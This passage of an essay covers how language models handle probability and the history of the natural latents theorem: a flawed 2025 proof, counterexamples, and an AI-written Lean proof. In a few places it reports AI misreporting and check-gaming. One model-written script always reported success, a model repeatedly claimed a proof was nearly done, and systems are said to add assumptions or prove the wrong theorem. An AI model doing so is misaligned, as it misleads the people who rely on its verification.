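In the separate conversations, DeepSeek gave every number in this sum correctly. It could do the arithmetic but had answered a different question, about batteries that happened to be charged slowly. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake with fast charging.

Problems get harder again when the model has to work out the structure of the data. In September 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features, then asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case and, separately, for a decision with stated costs. They split the total loss in two:

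total loss = loss from a wrong probability + loss from not acting on the stated probability.

The second part can be negative. If the true probability is 0.3 and acting is right only above 0.4, a model that reports 0.5 and still doesn't act has made two errors that cancel out. A correct decision is therefore weak evidence that the probability was correct.

With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly when they could reason first. With three or five, they had losses, mainly from wrong probabilities. But the scoring assumed that only the *number* of active features matters, which the prompts did not state. With five features, about 50 past cases have the same number of active features as a new case with two, but only about five have the same two active. A model that looked for exact matches would therefore have a defensible reason for giving a different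 answer. Scoring the answers by exact matches instead reduced the losses. The study did not test any GPT-6 model, so how those models would do is unknown.

### When the model supplies the numbers

Inconsistency is much more common when models have to judge the probabilities themselves. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people. Models now have less trouble with the basic rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never broke this rule in 50 items. But its probabilities moved the wrong way in 29% of another set of items, where the probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity grows.

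In July 2026, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether frontier models obey the law of total probability (*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*). One can ask a model directly what share of a population would give some answer, or repeatedly split the population in two, ask about each of the resulting small groups, and add up the results weighted by group size. The two methods should agree, but the researchers found widespread violations.

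When models simulated survey respondents, the sum over small groups was often closer to human data than the direct answer. Wolf and colleagues call this the *macro fallacy* and conclude that the models contain information about the small groups that they don't reliably use when asked about the whole.

The problem persists in newer models. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to estimate the populations of 30 US census tracts in and around Chicago and, separately, of each of the 89 block groups that make up those tracts. A tract's population is exactly the sum of its block groups' populations, but the models' block-group estimates typically added up to about 12% more or less than their own estimate for the tract. Random variation between runs would produce roughly half that gap. More reasoning made GPT-6.1 Sol's answers vary less between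 runs but didn't make its block-group and tract estimates more consistent with each other.

Estimates that don't add up need not involve faulty reasoning, since each can be a sensible guess from the information in its question. An estimator that has little information about an area does well to guess near the typical size. If it does this for each of five block groups, their total can be far above its estimate for the tract, which it has also pulled towards a typical size. Simple regressions with the same information as the models showed the same pattern.

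Such inconsistencies matter for one proposed approach to safe AI. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. It can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and its training is meant to make the two answers agree. Potash wanted to know how closely the two answers agree in ordinary models without such training.

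In one of his problems, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to infer from track records whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful. The probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful, 0.374 if it isn't, and 0.307 overall. Other problems replace the numbers with words such as "usually", or ask about claims with several linked parts.

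Across all these problems, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its sums by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Smaller models had larger gaps. On verbal problems with linked claims, the gaps for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were equivalent to 15 to 20 points for a probability near 50%. Longer reasoning did not help here either. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900.

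When the direct answer and the sum disagree, it is not obvious which to trust. Wolf and colleagues often found the sum better. In Potash's test, the sum was closer to the truth in fewer than half of the cases for every model. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared two specialised classifiers, Laya and Jev, that sort messages into categories and subcategories. On one dataset, going through the categories raised Laya's accuracy by 21 points and lowered Jev's by 23.

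### Stated and implied probabilities

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and researchers can compare these probabilities with the model's answers to questions. Mondal and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about simple random events, such as the sum of two dice. They also gave the models an unfinished sentence about the same event and recorded the probabilities for the next token. If a model answers that 7 is the most likely sum, it should also give "7" the highest probability in the sentence.

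Models did well on the questions but much worse on the sentences. Unrelated earlier events and partial information about the outcome shifted their predictions in ways they shouldn't have. With the hospital survey, Llama 3.3-70B chose the correct 11% for anxiety with near certainty. In a free conversation about the same figures, it named anxiety as the most common condition, then contradicted this by calculating 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety.

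The model made a wrong claim and then calculated correctly. This is a reason to distrust conclusions that a model states before deriving them, but it is not evidence that the model derives badly. Next-token probabilities are also a questionable measure of belief, because they reflect how people write as well as the probabilities of dice rolls. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and the test does not appear to have been repeated on a current reasoning model, which would normally work through the figures before replying.

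### "Probably" and "might"

Derivations in prose often use words such as "probably" in place of numbers, and these words follow their own rules of inference. For example, "probably A" and "probably B" do not together imply "probably A and B". A fair die will probably show at most 4, and it will probably show at least 3, since each has a probability of 2/3. But the probability of both is only 1/3, because only 3 and 4 meet both conditions.

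Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions of this kind. Many models favoured one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose answer was "yes" or on those whose answer was "no", whichever was lower. Only nine of the 29 beat chance. Rewording the negation in a question without changing its meaning changed accuracy by up to 64 points.

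One rule that the paper lists as valid fails as written. It infers "B is at least as likely as A" from "probably, if A then B". If A is certain and B has a probability of 0.6, then "if A then B" is probable, but B is less likely than A. The benchmark's actual questions may be sounder, because the example question for another rule with the same problem states "if A then B" as a fact, which makes the inference valid. In any case, one doubtful rule among thirteen wouldn't explain the general lean towards "yes" or "no".

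Unlike the census estimates, these questions test inference. But most of the models tested were open-weight, with only a few closed frontier models for reference. GPT-5 was not tested, and the closest model to it was GPT-5.4-mini. Hasan and colleagues also cite a study that found GPT-5's numerical ratings internally consistent, though that study used only one style of prompt. The results are a good reason to replace "probably" with a number in any derivation that someone has to check, but they are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

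### Inconsistency as a warning sign

A consistency test needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for research where nobody knows the answer yet. In Potash's experiment, a model's direct answers were two to five times further from the truth when they differed greatly from its sums than when the two agreed. This is partly arithmetic, because if two answers to the same question differ, at least one must be wrong.

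Agreement is much weaker evidence. Shah and colleagues included a crude formula that multiplies each area by the county's average population density. Its estimates add up perfectly but are off by 62% for a typical tract.

The same can happen in a derivation. The two monitors each miss 1% of sabotage attempts, and a model that wrongly treats their misses as independent gets 0.0001 for the probability that both miss. If the model instead splits the attempts into those the first monitor catches and those it misses, it gets 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01, which is also 0.0001. The two calculations agree on a wrong figure because both assume independence.

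## The natural latents theorem: a published proof and its counterexample

People also make invalid steps in probabilistic derivations, and experts can miss them. In August 2025, alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell posted a theorem about approximate independence on the forum LessWrong that turned out to be false. The mistake was their own, not a language model's, and readers took about two months to find it. By then a larger result depended on the theorem.

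### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

Two agents can make identical predictions while using quite different concepts. If one is a person and the other an AI system, the person would want to know whether the system's internal variables correspond to any human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when such a correspondence must exist.

In their setup, Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the relation between the observables with a hidden variable, or *latent*, and the two latents may be completely different. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. She can have one if her latent meets two conditions:

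- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. For example, temperature is a natural latent when the observables are two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk carries no information about the other.

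Bob's latent only has to mediate. In the exact case, redundancy means that Alice can compute her latent as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂) and get the same value. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Alice's latent has only one possible value once we know Bob's.

Alice can't get the guarantee from a weaker condition. X₁ is itself a mediator, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about it. The same holds with X₁ and X₂ swapped. Bob could therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be a function of each one separately.

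Real latents rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the failures in bits:

mediation error = I(X₁;X₂ | Λ)

redundancy errors = H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂)

The guarantee then weakens gradually as the errors grow. Once we know Bob's latent, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors.

### Two batches of coin flips

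The worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Carol makes two batches of 1,000 flips, and these batches are the observables. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias has a mediation error of exactly zero.

Now consider whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. So this majority is nearly redundant, and the theorem implies that the bias determines it to within 0.058 bits. But the majority is a poor mediator, because even when we know that the first batch had more heads, learning that it had 90% heads makes a second batch with 90% heads far more likely.

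The bias has the opposite problem. It mediates perfectly, but one batch is enough to estimate it only to within a percentage point or two. All its further decimal places remain unknown, so its redundancy errors are infinite under the definition above.

A weaker definition of redundancy avoids this. It requires only that either observable give nearly as much information about the latent as both together, and its errors are

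I(X₂;Λ | X₁) and I(X₁;Λ | X₂).

The bias scores fairly well by this measure. One batch gives about 4.4 bits of information on the bias, and the second batch adds only about half a bit. The unknown decimal places don't matter, because neither batch carries information about them.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets the stricter conditions *deterministic* and one that meets the weaker conditions *stochastic*. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one.

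### Why they wanted to remove the randomness

Stochastic natural latents are more common than deterministic ones but less useful, because anyone can attach any amount of random noise to a stochastic latent without changing its errors, and Alice could never recover that noise from Bob's latent. Deterministic natural latents have the translation guarantee, and an earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, shows that they are approximately unique, apart from relabelling.

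Wentworth and Lorell therefore conjectured that if a stochastic natural latent exists with errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors not much larger. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

An obvious approach is to round the latent. If Carol rounds the bias to the nearest 10%, one batch is usually enough to determine the rounded value. But the two batches are then no longer independent given that value, because each carries information about where the true bias lies within the rounding interval. Coarser rounding reduces the redundancy errors but increases the mediation error, so a proof using this approach has to show that some level of rounding always keeps both kinds of error small.

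Their route to a proof began with *resampling*. Look only at X₂, and draw a new latent Λ′ at random from the distribution P(Λ | X₂). Since Λ′ depends on nothing but X₂, one of its redundancy errors, I(X₁;Λ′ | X₂), is exactly zero. The theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), posted on 21 August, concerns the other one. If both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, then supposedly

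I(X₂;Λ′ | X₁) ≤ 9ε.

The coin example is consistent with this. Carol would use the second batch to work out how probable each bias is, then draw one at random according to those probabilities. A calculation with normal distributions shows that drawing the bias this way raises the error from 0.5 bits to about 0.79, a factor of only 1.6.

A day later they posted a proof of the full conjecture, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof starts from the resampled latent, with one error at zero and the others at 9ε or less, and improves it until no error can fall without another rising. Then any two latent values that can occur with the same X₂ imply the same probabilities for X₁. Merging such values raises none of the errors, and the merged latent is a function of X₂. This last argument needs one error to be exactly zero, which resampling provided.

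Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of four months on the problem. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it.

### Two sound steps that don't fit together

The proof of the resampling theorem has three steps.

1. **Shrink the errors.** Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise a fixed blank value. This multiplies every error by p. If the theorem had a counterexample, it would therefore also have counterexamples with errors as small as we like, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
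2. **Approximate.** When two distributions P and Q are close, their KL divergence is approximately 2 Σ (√P − √Q)², in units based on the natural logarithm.
3. **Use geometry.** The sum in step 2 is an ordinary squared distance. The path from P(Λ | X₂) to P(Λ′ | X₁) consists of three stretches, each with an average length of at most √(ε/2). The whole path is at most three times as long, and squaring gives the factor of 9.

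Step 1 is correct, and the approximation in step 2 is standard. But the approximation is accurate only if the *ratio* of the two probabilities is close to 1 for each outcome that matters. Step 1 shrinks the probabilities and their difference proportionally, so the ratio does not change.

Take an outcome with probability 4z under P and z under Q, where step 1 makes z as small as we like. All the remaining probability is on the blank value. The KL divergence is

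4z ln 4 + (1 − 4z) ln[(1 − 4z)/(1 − z)] ≈ 5.55z − 3z = 2.55z,

while the approximation gives

2(√(4z) − √z)² = 2z,

apart from a negligible contribution from the blank value. Both figures go to zero with z, but the true one is always about 27% larger. The gap widens as the ratio grows:

| Probability under P divided by probability under Q | KL divergence | Approximation | True value divided by approximation |
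|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.00484z | 0.00476z | 1.02 |
| 4 | 2.55z | 2z | 1.27 |
| 100 | 362z | 162z | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 million z | 2.0 million z | 6.4 |

No fixed correction factor would repair the step, because the last column has no upper limit.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in mid-October while working through the proof for a project at Dovetail, a research group. Gillen had already commented on the post that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and made him suspicious, though everything else made sense to him. The shrinking step is valid, but it rules out the approximation used in the next step.

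Their report is in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The authors first replied that the neglected third-order term still goes to zero, because the whole expansion is multiplied by a probability that goes to zero. That is true, but the terms they had kept go to zero at the same rate. In the example, the kept terms come to 2z and the neglected ones to 0.55z. After rechecking the code and the algebra, the authors agreed that the approximation needs the ratio to be near 1.

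### A counterexample with a fire alarm

A gap in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, since another proof might exist. Gillen and Harwood also had a numerical counterexample in which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10. Later counterexamples, with probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, multiplied it by far more, and in one family the factor goes to infinity. That family rules out replacing the 9 in the bound with any larger constant under the same assumptions.

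A simple example shows what goes wrong. Suppose there is a fire and the alarm rings with probability b, the alarm rings without a fire with probability b, and otherwise neither happens. Let X₁ be whether there is a fire, X₂ be whether the alarm rings, and the latent Λ be equal to X₁.

One redundancy error is zero, because X₁ determines Λ. The other is the uncertainty about the fire given only the alarm's state. If the alarm is silent, there is no fire. If it rings, which has probability 2b, a fire has probability 1/2, which is one bit of uncertainty. Averaged over both cases, the error is 2b bits.

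Now resample from the alarm. If the alarm is silent, Λ′ is "no fire". If it rings, a fair coin decides. So after a false alarm, Λ′ is "fire" half the time. Someone who knows only that there is no fire would have given this a probability of about b/2, while someone who also knows about the alarm would have given it ½. When b is tiny, that is an enormous difference, and it makes the new error about

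(b/2) × [log₂(1/b) + 0.44] bits.

Dividing by the old error of 2b gives the factor by which resampling has increased it:

[log₂(1/b) + 0.44] / 4.

If b is 1%, the factor is 1.8. If b is one in a million, it is 5.1, still within the bound. At one in a trillion it is 10.1, which breaks the bound, and it keeps growing as b shrinks. (The theorem assumes that every combination of values is possible, but giving the impossible ones a small enough probability barely changes these figures.)

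The original Λ is never "fire" when there is no fire, so the original errors give this combination no weight. The trouble is that resampling does produce it, which adds a large term to the KL divergence because the prediction from X₁ gave it almost no probability.

The example refutes the resampling theorem but not the larger conjecture. The fire in the example is already a good deterministic latent, with a mediation error of 0 and redundancy errors of 0 and 2b.

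### Real counterexamples that looked like rounding errors

Wentworth and Lorell had tested their theorem numerically before posting it, by searching for distributions that made the new error as large as possible. In the worst case they reported, the new error was about four times the sum of the two original errors. They took this as support for the theorem and as a hint that they could tighten the bound.

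They had come across counterexamples like Gillen and Harwood's, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen and Harwood nearly did the same. They were looking for evidence for a tighter bound, and had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step. When the code produced violations, one of them spent a full day looking for the bug before doubting the theorem.

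The suspicion was reasonable, because this theorem fails in extreme cases, where ordinary computer arithmetic is least reliable. Standard floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so a computer rounds 1 − 10⁻²⁰ to exactly 1. In the example with probabilities 4z and z, this rounding would remove the −3z term and give a KL divergence of 5.55z instead of 2.55z.

Gillen and Harwood settled the matter with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics that can calculate to many more digits. Even SymPy sometimes lost precision without warning, which caused a few errors in their figures. The authors had trouble reproducing one of Gillen and Harwood's results, getting a factor of 3.4 instead of 9.77, because they had divided by the sum of the original errors while Gillen and Harwood had divided by the largest one.

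### Attempts at a repair

The authors thanked the two for finding the mistake and posted their progress in the comments. They soon thought it more than 80% likely that the mistake was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". It did not affect the translation theorem, because that theorem's proof doesn't use resampling.

They first tried to keep KL divergence and prove something weaker. One conjecture was that if a distribution is forced to satisfy two conditions, one after the other, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the result is at most a constant times the sum of the divergences for each condition separately. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version. For the two redundancy conditions, though, the authors got a proof with a constant of 1 "after some back and forth last night with an LLM". The proof is short and uses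 a standard inequality about sums of logarithms. The author who posted it called this a small positive update on how useful language models were for the work.

The lemma is correct, but the larger proof still fails. The lemma weights each outcome by its original probability, while the resampling theorem requires the probabilities after resampling. In the fire example, the failure comes from an outcome whose original probability is zero, so the lemma gives it no weight.

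On 31 October Lorell posted a theorem that does hold, with a different measure of error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so the logarithm of the ratio never exceeds one bit. An outcome that one distribution almost excludes therefore can't produce an unlimited penalty. The square root of this divergence is also a distance, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The geometric argument from step 3 then works without shrinking anything or approximating.

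Suppose resampling uses X₁ this time, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the original redundancy errors for X₁ and X₂, now in Jensen-Shannon terms. The new latent has no error for X₁, and its error for X₂ is at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

The same bound holds for the mediation error, with the original mediation error in place of ε₂. If all the original errors equal ε, the bound is 9ε, the same constant as in the failed theorem. In the fire example, where resampling uses the alarm, the Jensen-Shannon error is about 0.62b bits before resampling and 0.56b after, however small b is.

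The measure is stable, but its cap of one bit makes it insensitive to the difference between a predicted probability of one in a thousand and one in a trillion, which could matter a great deal if the event is a catastrophe. The translation theorem also uses entropy and KL divergence, so the new bound doesn't carry over to it directly. Lorell was unsure whether to switch the rest of the theory to the new measure.

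One reader also used a language model to check the repaired theorem. He or she had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write code to search for counterexamples and reported that it found none, but had not read the code. The first script always ended by printing that all examples verified the theorem, regardless of the results. The second replaced every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰. The fire alarm example contradicts the original theorem only when b is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so a search with that cutoff could easily have missed the kind of counterexample found in October. The proof establishes Lorell's theorem, and this search added little evidence for it.

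None of this restored the proof that stochastic natural latents imply deterministic ones, but there was still reason to think the conjecture was true. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* points out that two simple deterministic latents are always available. One copies an observable, say X₁. It mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₁ | X₂), which is small when the observables nearly determine each other. The other is a constant, whose only error is I(X₁;X₂), which is small when the observables are nearly independent. Between these extremes, Gillen searched numerically for the best stochastic and deterministic latents. In the family of distributions that Harwood describes in detail, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about twice that of the best stochastic one.

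After the experience in October, a numerical pattern like this could not settle the question. Wentworth and Lorell never managed to repair their proof, and the conjecture stayed open until August 2026, when Lorell posted a machine-checked proof produced with help from language models.

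## The natural latents theorem proved again by AI in Lean

After finding the flaw, Gillen and Harwood tried part-time for several months to prove or refute the conjecture. In January 2026 they reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had done neither. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem "in the next year or two".

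On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced an AI-written Lean proof that had taken seven months. It shows that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose total error is at most a constant factor larger. Lorell had not read the proof closely, but there were good reasons to believe it.

### Why the simplest latents are not enough

For the two observables X and Y, the constant latent, the copy of X and the copy of Y have total errors of I(X;Y), H(X | Y) and H(Y | X) respectively. Gillen and Harwood hoped to show that no stochastic latent can have a total error far below the smallest of these three. That would have proved the conjecture, because one of the three latents would always be good enough.

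A reader ruled this plan out with a counterexample in a comment. Let X and Y be strings of 2,000 random bits that share their first 1,000 bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent. This fits the rule in Wentworth and Lorell's paper that an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them. But I(X;Y), H(X | Y) and H(Y | X) are each 1,000 bits, so all three simple latents fail badly. A general proof therefore has to construct a latent suited to each distribution, or show that one exists without constructing it.

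Gillen and Harwood nearly settled the special case in which X and Y are correlated fair bits. There the best deterministic latent has at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They lacked only a proof that their stochastic latent was optimal globally, not just locally. For observables with three values each, the largest ratios they trusted were around 1.79, but their optimiser often got stuck on suboptimal latents.

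### What the theorem states

Lorell spent about a month trying out ways to have frontier language models write formal statements and proofs in Lean. The resulting theorem is that there is a constant C such that, for every joint distribution of X and Y over finitely many values, some function g gives a latent Γ = g(X, Y) with

I(X;Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y | Λ) + I(Λ;Y | X) + I(Λ;X | Y)]

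for every latent Λ. The left side is the total error of the deterministic latent, and the bracket is the total error of Λ by the weaker, stochastic definition. The same C works however many values X and Y can take.

In Lorell's first proof, C was 1771. The failed proof of 2025 had relied on a factor of 9.

With a constant this large, the theorem adds almost nothing for small observables. If X and Y are single bits, the errors of the constant latent and the copy of X add up to I(X;Y) + H(X | Y) = H(X), which is at most one bit. So even without the theorem, we know that the better of the two has an error of at most half a bit. With C = 1771, the theorem can improve on this only if the stochastic latent's total error is below 0.5/1771, or about 0.0003 bits. This threshold can be higher for larger observables. It is about 0.56 bits for long strings like those above, where the simple latents have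 errors of 1,000 bits.

### From 1771 to below 7

Other people soon improved the constant, also with language models. One reader used Anthropic's model Fable to bring it down to 698 and submitted the new code to Lorell's repository. Another reader then used Claude Opus 5 to rebuild everything from a clean copy. This confirmed that the proof compiled, had no steps left blank and used only Lean's three standard axioms. It also showed that the new code proved 698 for an intermediate quantity, while the main theorem in the repository still had 1771, so anyone who imported that theorem would have got the old constant.

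A later submission lowered the constant to 96, and its author was optimistic about getting to single digits. The constant has since fallen below 7. For two single-bit variables, the theorem is now informative when the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.07 bits, instead of 0.0003.

Others looked for lower bounds on C. A single distribution is enough to prove that C can't be smaller than some number, if every deterministic latent for it does badly compared with some stochastic one. This takes much less work than proving the theorem. With two binary observables, for example, there are only 15 deterministic latents to check, one for each way of grouping the four possible pairs of values.

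Lorell's numerical experiments repeatedly produced a ratio of about 1.838, close to Gillen and Harwood's 1.82, and he took this to be roughly the true value of C. One reader doubted it, and the GitHub user satchlj posted a Lean proof that C is at least 1.948. The lower bound is now above 2. The numerical searches had supported the right conclusion about the conjecture but missed the worst distributions, as the 2025 searches also had.

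### Why people believed a proof that its author had not read

Lorell declined to write the proof in prose, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company". He told a reader he had no idea why the problem was so hard. He had not read the proof's internals very carefully, which he described as both a drawback and a selling point of working in Lean.

If the kernel works correctly, a reader can ignore the thousands of lines between the statement and the end of the proof, but still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, describes this as a shift in what a person has to understand. The statement, definitions and assumptions are much shorter than the proof, and they are the part that encodes what the person meant.

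Small differences in the formal statement can matter a great deal. Lorell's theorem has one C for all distributions. If the formal statement had allowed a different C for each distribution, it would have looked almost the same but established little more than the exact case, which Wentworth and Lorell already understood. A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that differs in meaning from its informal counterpart, and Lean will accept a valid proof of one. One commenter on Lorell's announcement said that, in their experience, AI systems do prove something other than the intended theorem, even when the proof is fairly simple.

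Gillen had unusually good evidence that this had not happened here. He had written his own formal statement of the conjecture without AI and before Lorell's announcement, which made him less likely to copy mistakes from Lorell's version. A small amount of connecting code now derives Gillen's statement from Lorell's files. This should have been impossible if Lorell's definitions had been too weak, unless Gillen had independently made a compatible mistake.

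Gillen also ran the result through Lean's *Comparator*, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the statement and is harder to fool than an ordinary Lean build. He concluded that he did not need to trust any AI output, though he still had to trust Lean and his own reading of about a page of definitions.

Another reader did a quicker check by having a team of Sol and Opus models look for exploits in the proof and assess whether it matched the intended theorem. The models reported no problems, and the reader joked that the proof was therefore probably real, unless the AIs were all in a grand conspiracy. Someone replied that no conspiracy was necessary, since reading AI-generated text might put the reviewing models into the same frame of mind as the model that wrote it.

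Nobody tested whether that happened here, but it is plausible, because the models that Avena and colleagues tested became much less accurate after reading another model's wrong argument. An AI reviewer's approval is also hard to evaluate without repeating the review, though an objection can be easier to check. When Claude Opus 5 pointed out that the main theorem still had the old constant, anyone could check this by opening the file.

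### What still went wrong

At least one long attempt failed before the successful proof. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Fable to prove the same conjecture, in the background of other work. Fable claimed a similar result with a large constant, but the researcher did not trust it and asked for a Lean version. The researcher gave up after a week in which the model kept needing "only a couple more sessions". By then Fable had found and fixed flaws in its argument dozens of times, and it was unclear how much of the argument was real.

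An attempt like this has no clear stopping point when the proof is written in prose, because each repaired flaw is weak evidence that the proof is improving but also evidence that it had more flaws than anyone thought. Requiring Lean code did not make the attempt succeed, but it prevented a doubtful argument from being accepted as a theorem.

Gillen mentioned a different problem he had seen elsewhere, where AI systems add assumptions to make their job easier. The theorem with the extra assumption may be true, and its proof will compile, so only someone who compares its assumptions with the intended ones will notice that it leaves out the hard cases.

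A third kind of mistake occurred when satchlj extended the theorem to any number of observables, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. With more than two observables, the redundancy condition can mean two things:

- *Strong redundancy*: each observable alone is enough to recover the latent.
- *Weak redundancy*: any group containing all but one of the observables is enough.

The weak and strong conditions are the same for two observables, because leaving one out leaves only one, but they can be very different for three. For example, suppose the observables are the two fair coins from before and their xor, and the latent is the results of both coins. Any two observables determine the latent, and the latent determines all three observables, so it is an exact weak natural latent. It is not a strong one, because each observable alone leaves a full bit of uncertainty about it.

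The first version of the Lean proof gave a bound for weak natural latents, but satchlj had intended strong ones. satchlj had looked at the formal statements and definitions and been happy with them, then noticed the mix-up while describing the result to others. An update soon covered both conditions and everything in between.

A human made this mistake even after inspecting the statement, which was short. Every definition was sensible and the theorem was true, so neither the kernel nor a check for strange definitions would have caught the mistake. An independent formal statement like Gillen's probably would have, because connecting code can't turn a bound for weak natural latents into one for strong natural latents without the missing proof.

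### A counterexample short enough to check by hand

One of the people working on the theorem disliked that it adds the three errors together. With a sum, the deterministic latent may have a larger mediation error than the stochastic one in exchange for smaller redundancy errors. This person wanted a cleaner result, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error is no larger than the stochastic latent's and its redundancy error is at most a constant times the stochastic latent's.

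A reader who called the subject "above my head" posted a reply by Claude Opus 5 with a counterexample. The counterexample takes only a few minutes to verify, unlike the Lean proof.

Let X be a fair bit and let Y be X flipped with probability 0.11. The four pairs of values then have these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.445 | 0.055 |
| X = 1 | 0.055 | 0.445 |

The number 0.11 is convenient because a coin that lands heads 11% of the time has almost exactly half a bit of entropy. So H(X | Y) and H(Y | X) are both 0.5 bits, and I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

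The stochastic latent Λ reveals X one time in ten, at random, and is otherwise blank (an erasure). Its errors are easy to calculate:

- When Λ is blank, X and Y still share 0.5 bits. When Λ reveals X, they share nothing more. The mediation error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 bits.
- For someone who already knows Y, Λ removes the remaining half bit of uncertainty about X one time in ten. This redundancy error is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 bits.
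- For someone who already knows X, Y carries no further information about Λ, so the other redundancy error is zero.

A deterministic latent with a mediation error of at most 0.45 cannot be constant, because the constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5. It must therefore give different labels to at least two of the four cells in the table.

A circuit of the table runs from the top left cell to the top right, bottom right, bottom left and back, so each step stays within one row or column. If the labels are not all the same, the label changes at least twice on this circuit, because it has to return to its starting value. If it changes between the two cells of the top row, someone who knows that X = 0 is still unsure of the label. Those cells have probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11 within the row, so the uncertainty is half a bit. X is 0 half the time, so this change adds 0.25 bits to the redundancy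 error. By symmetry, a change in the other row or in either column adds the same amount.

Two label changes therefore add at least 0.5 bits of error. A copy of X reaches this minimum because its label changes in both columns but never within a row. The smallest total redundancy error for an admissible deterministic latent is 0.5 bits, ten times the stochastic latent's 0.05. If Λ reveals X one time in a hundred, the ratio is 100. The ratio has no upper bound as Λ reveals X less often, so no constant multiple of the stochastic error can bound the deterministic error.

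Lorell's theorem easily holds in this example. The stochastic latent's total error is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 bits, the same as for the constant latent and the copy of X. The stochastic latent is a random mixture of those two, so its errors lie between theirs. A deterministic latent can't copy X with probability one-tenth, so a strict cap on the mediation error can force it to switch from the constant to a full copy.

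Claude's reply also pointed out that the example stops working if the cap is 0.05 bits higher, because the constant latent is then allowed and has no redundancy error. The example also can't refute a version in which the mediation error may double. In that version, the cap excludes the constant latent only if Λ reveals X more than half the time, and in that case a copy of X has less than twice the redundancy error of Λ. The person who had proposed the strict version agreed that it was false and was already considering a weaker one.

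The argument is short enough for people to check themselves, so nobody had to decide how far to trust Claude, or the reader who passed it on without being able to follow it. The argument also explains why the strict version fails, which helps people decide what to try next.

### What an unreadable proof is good for

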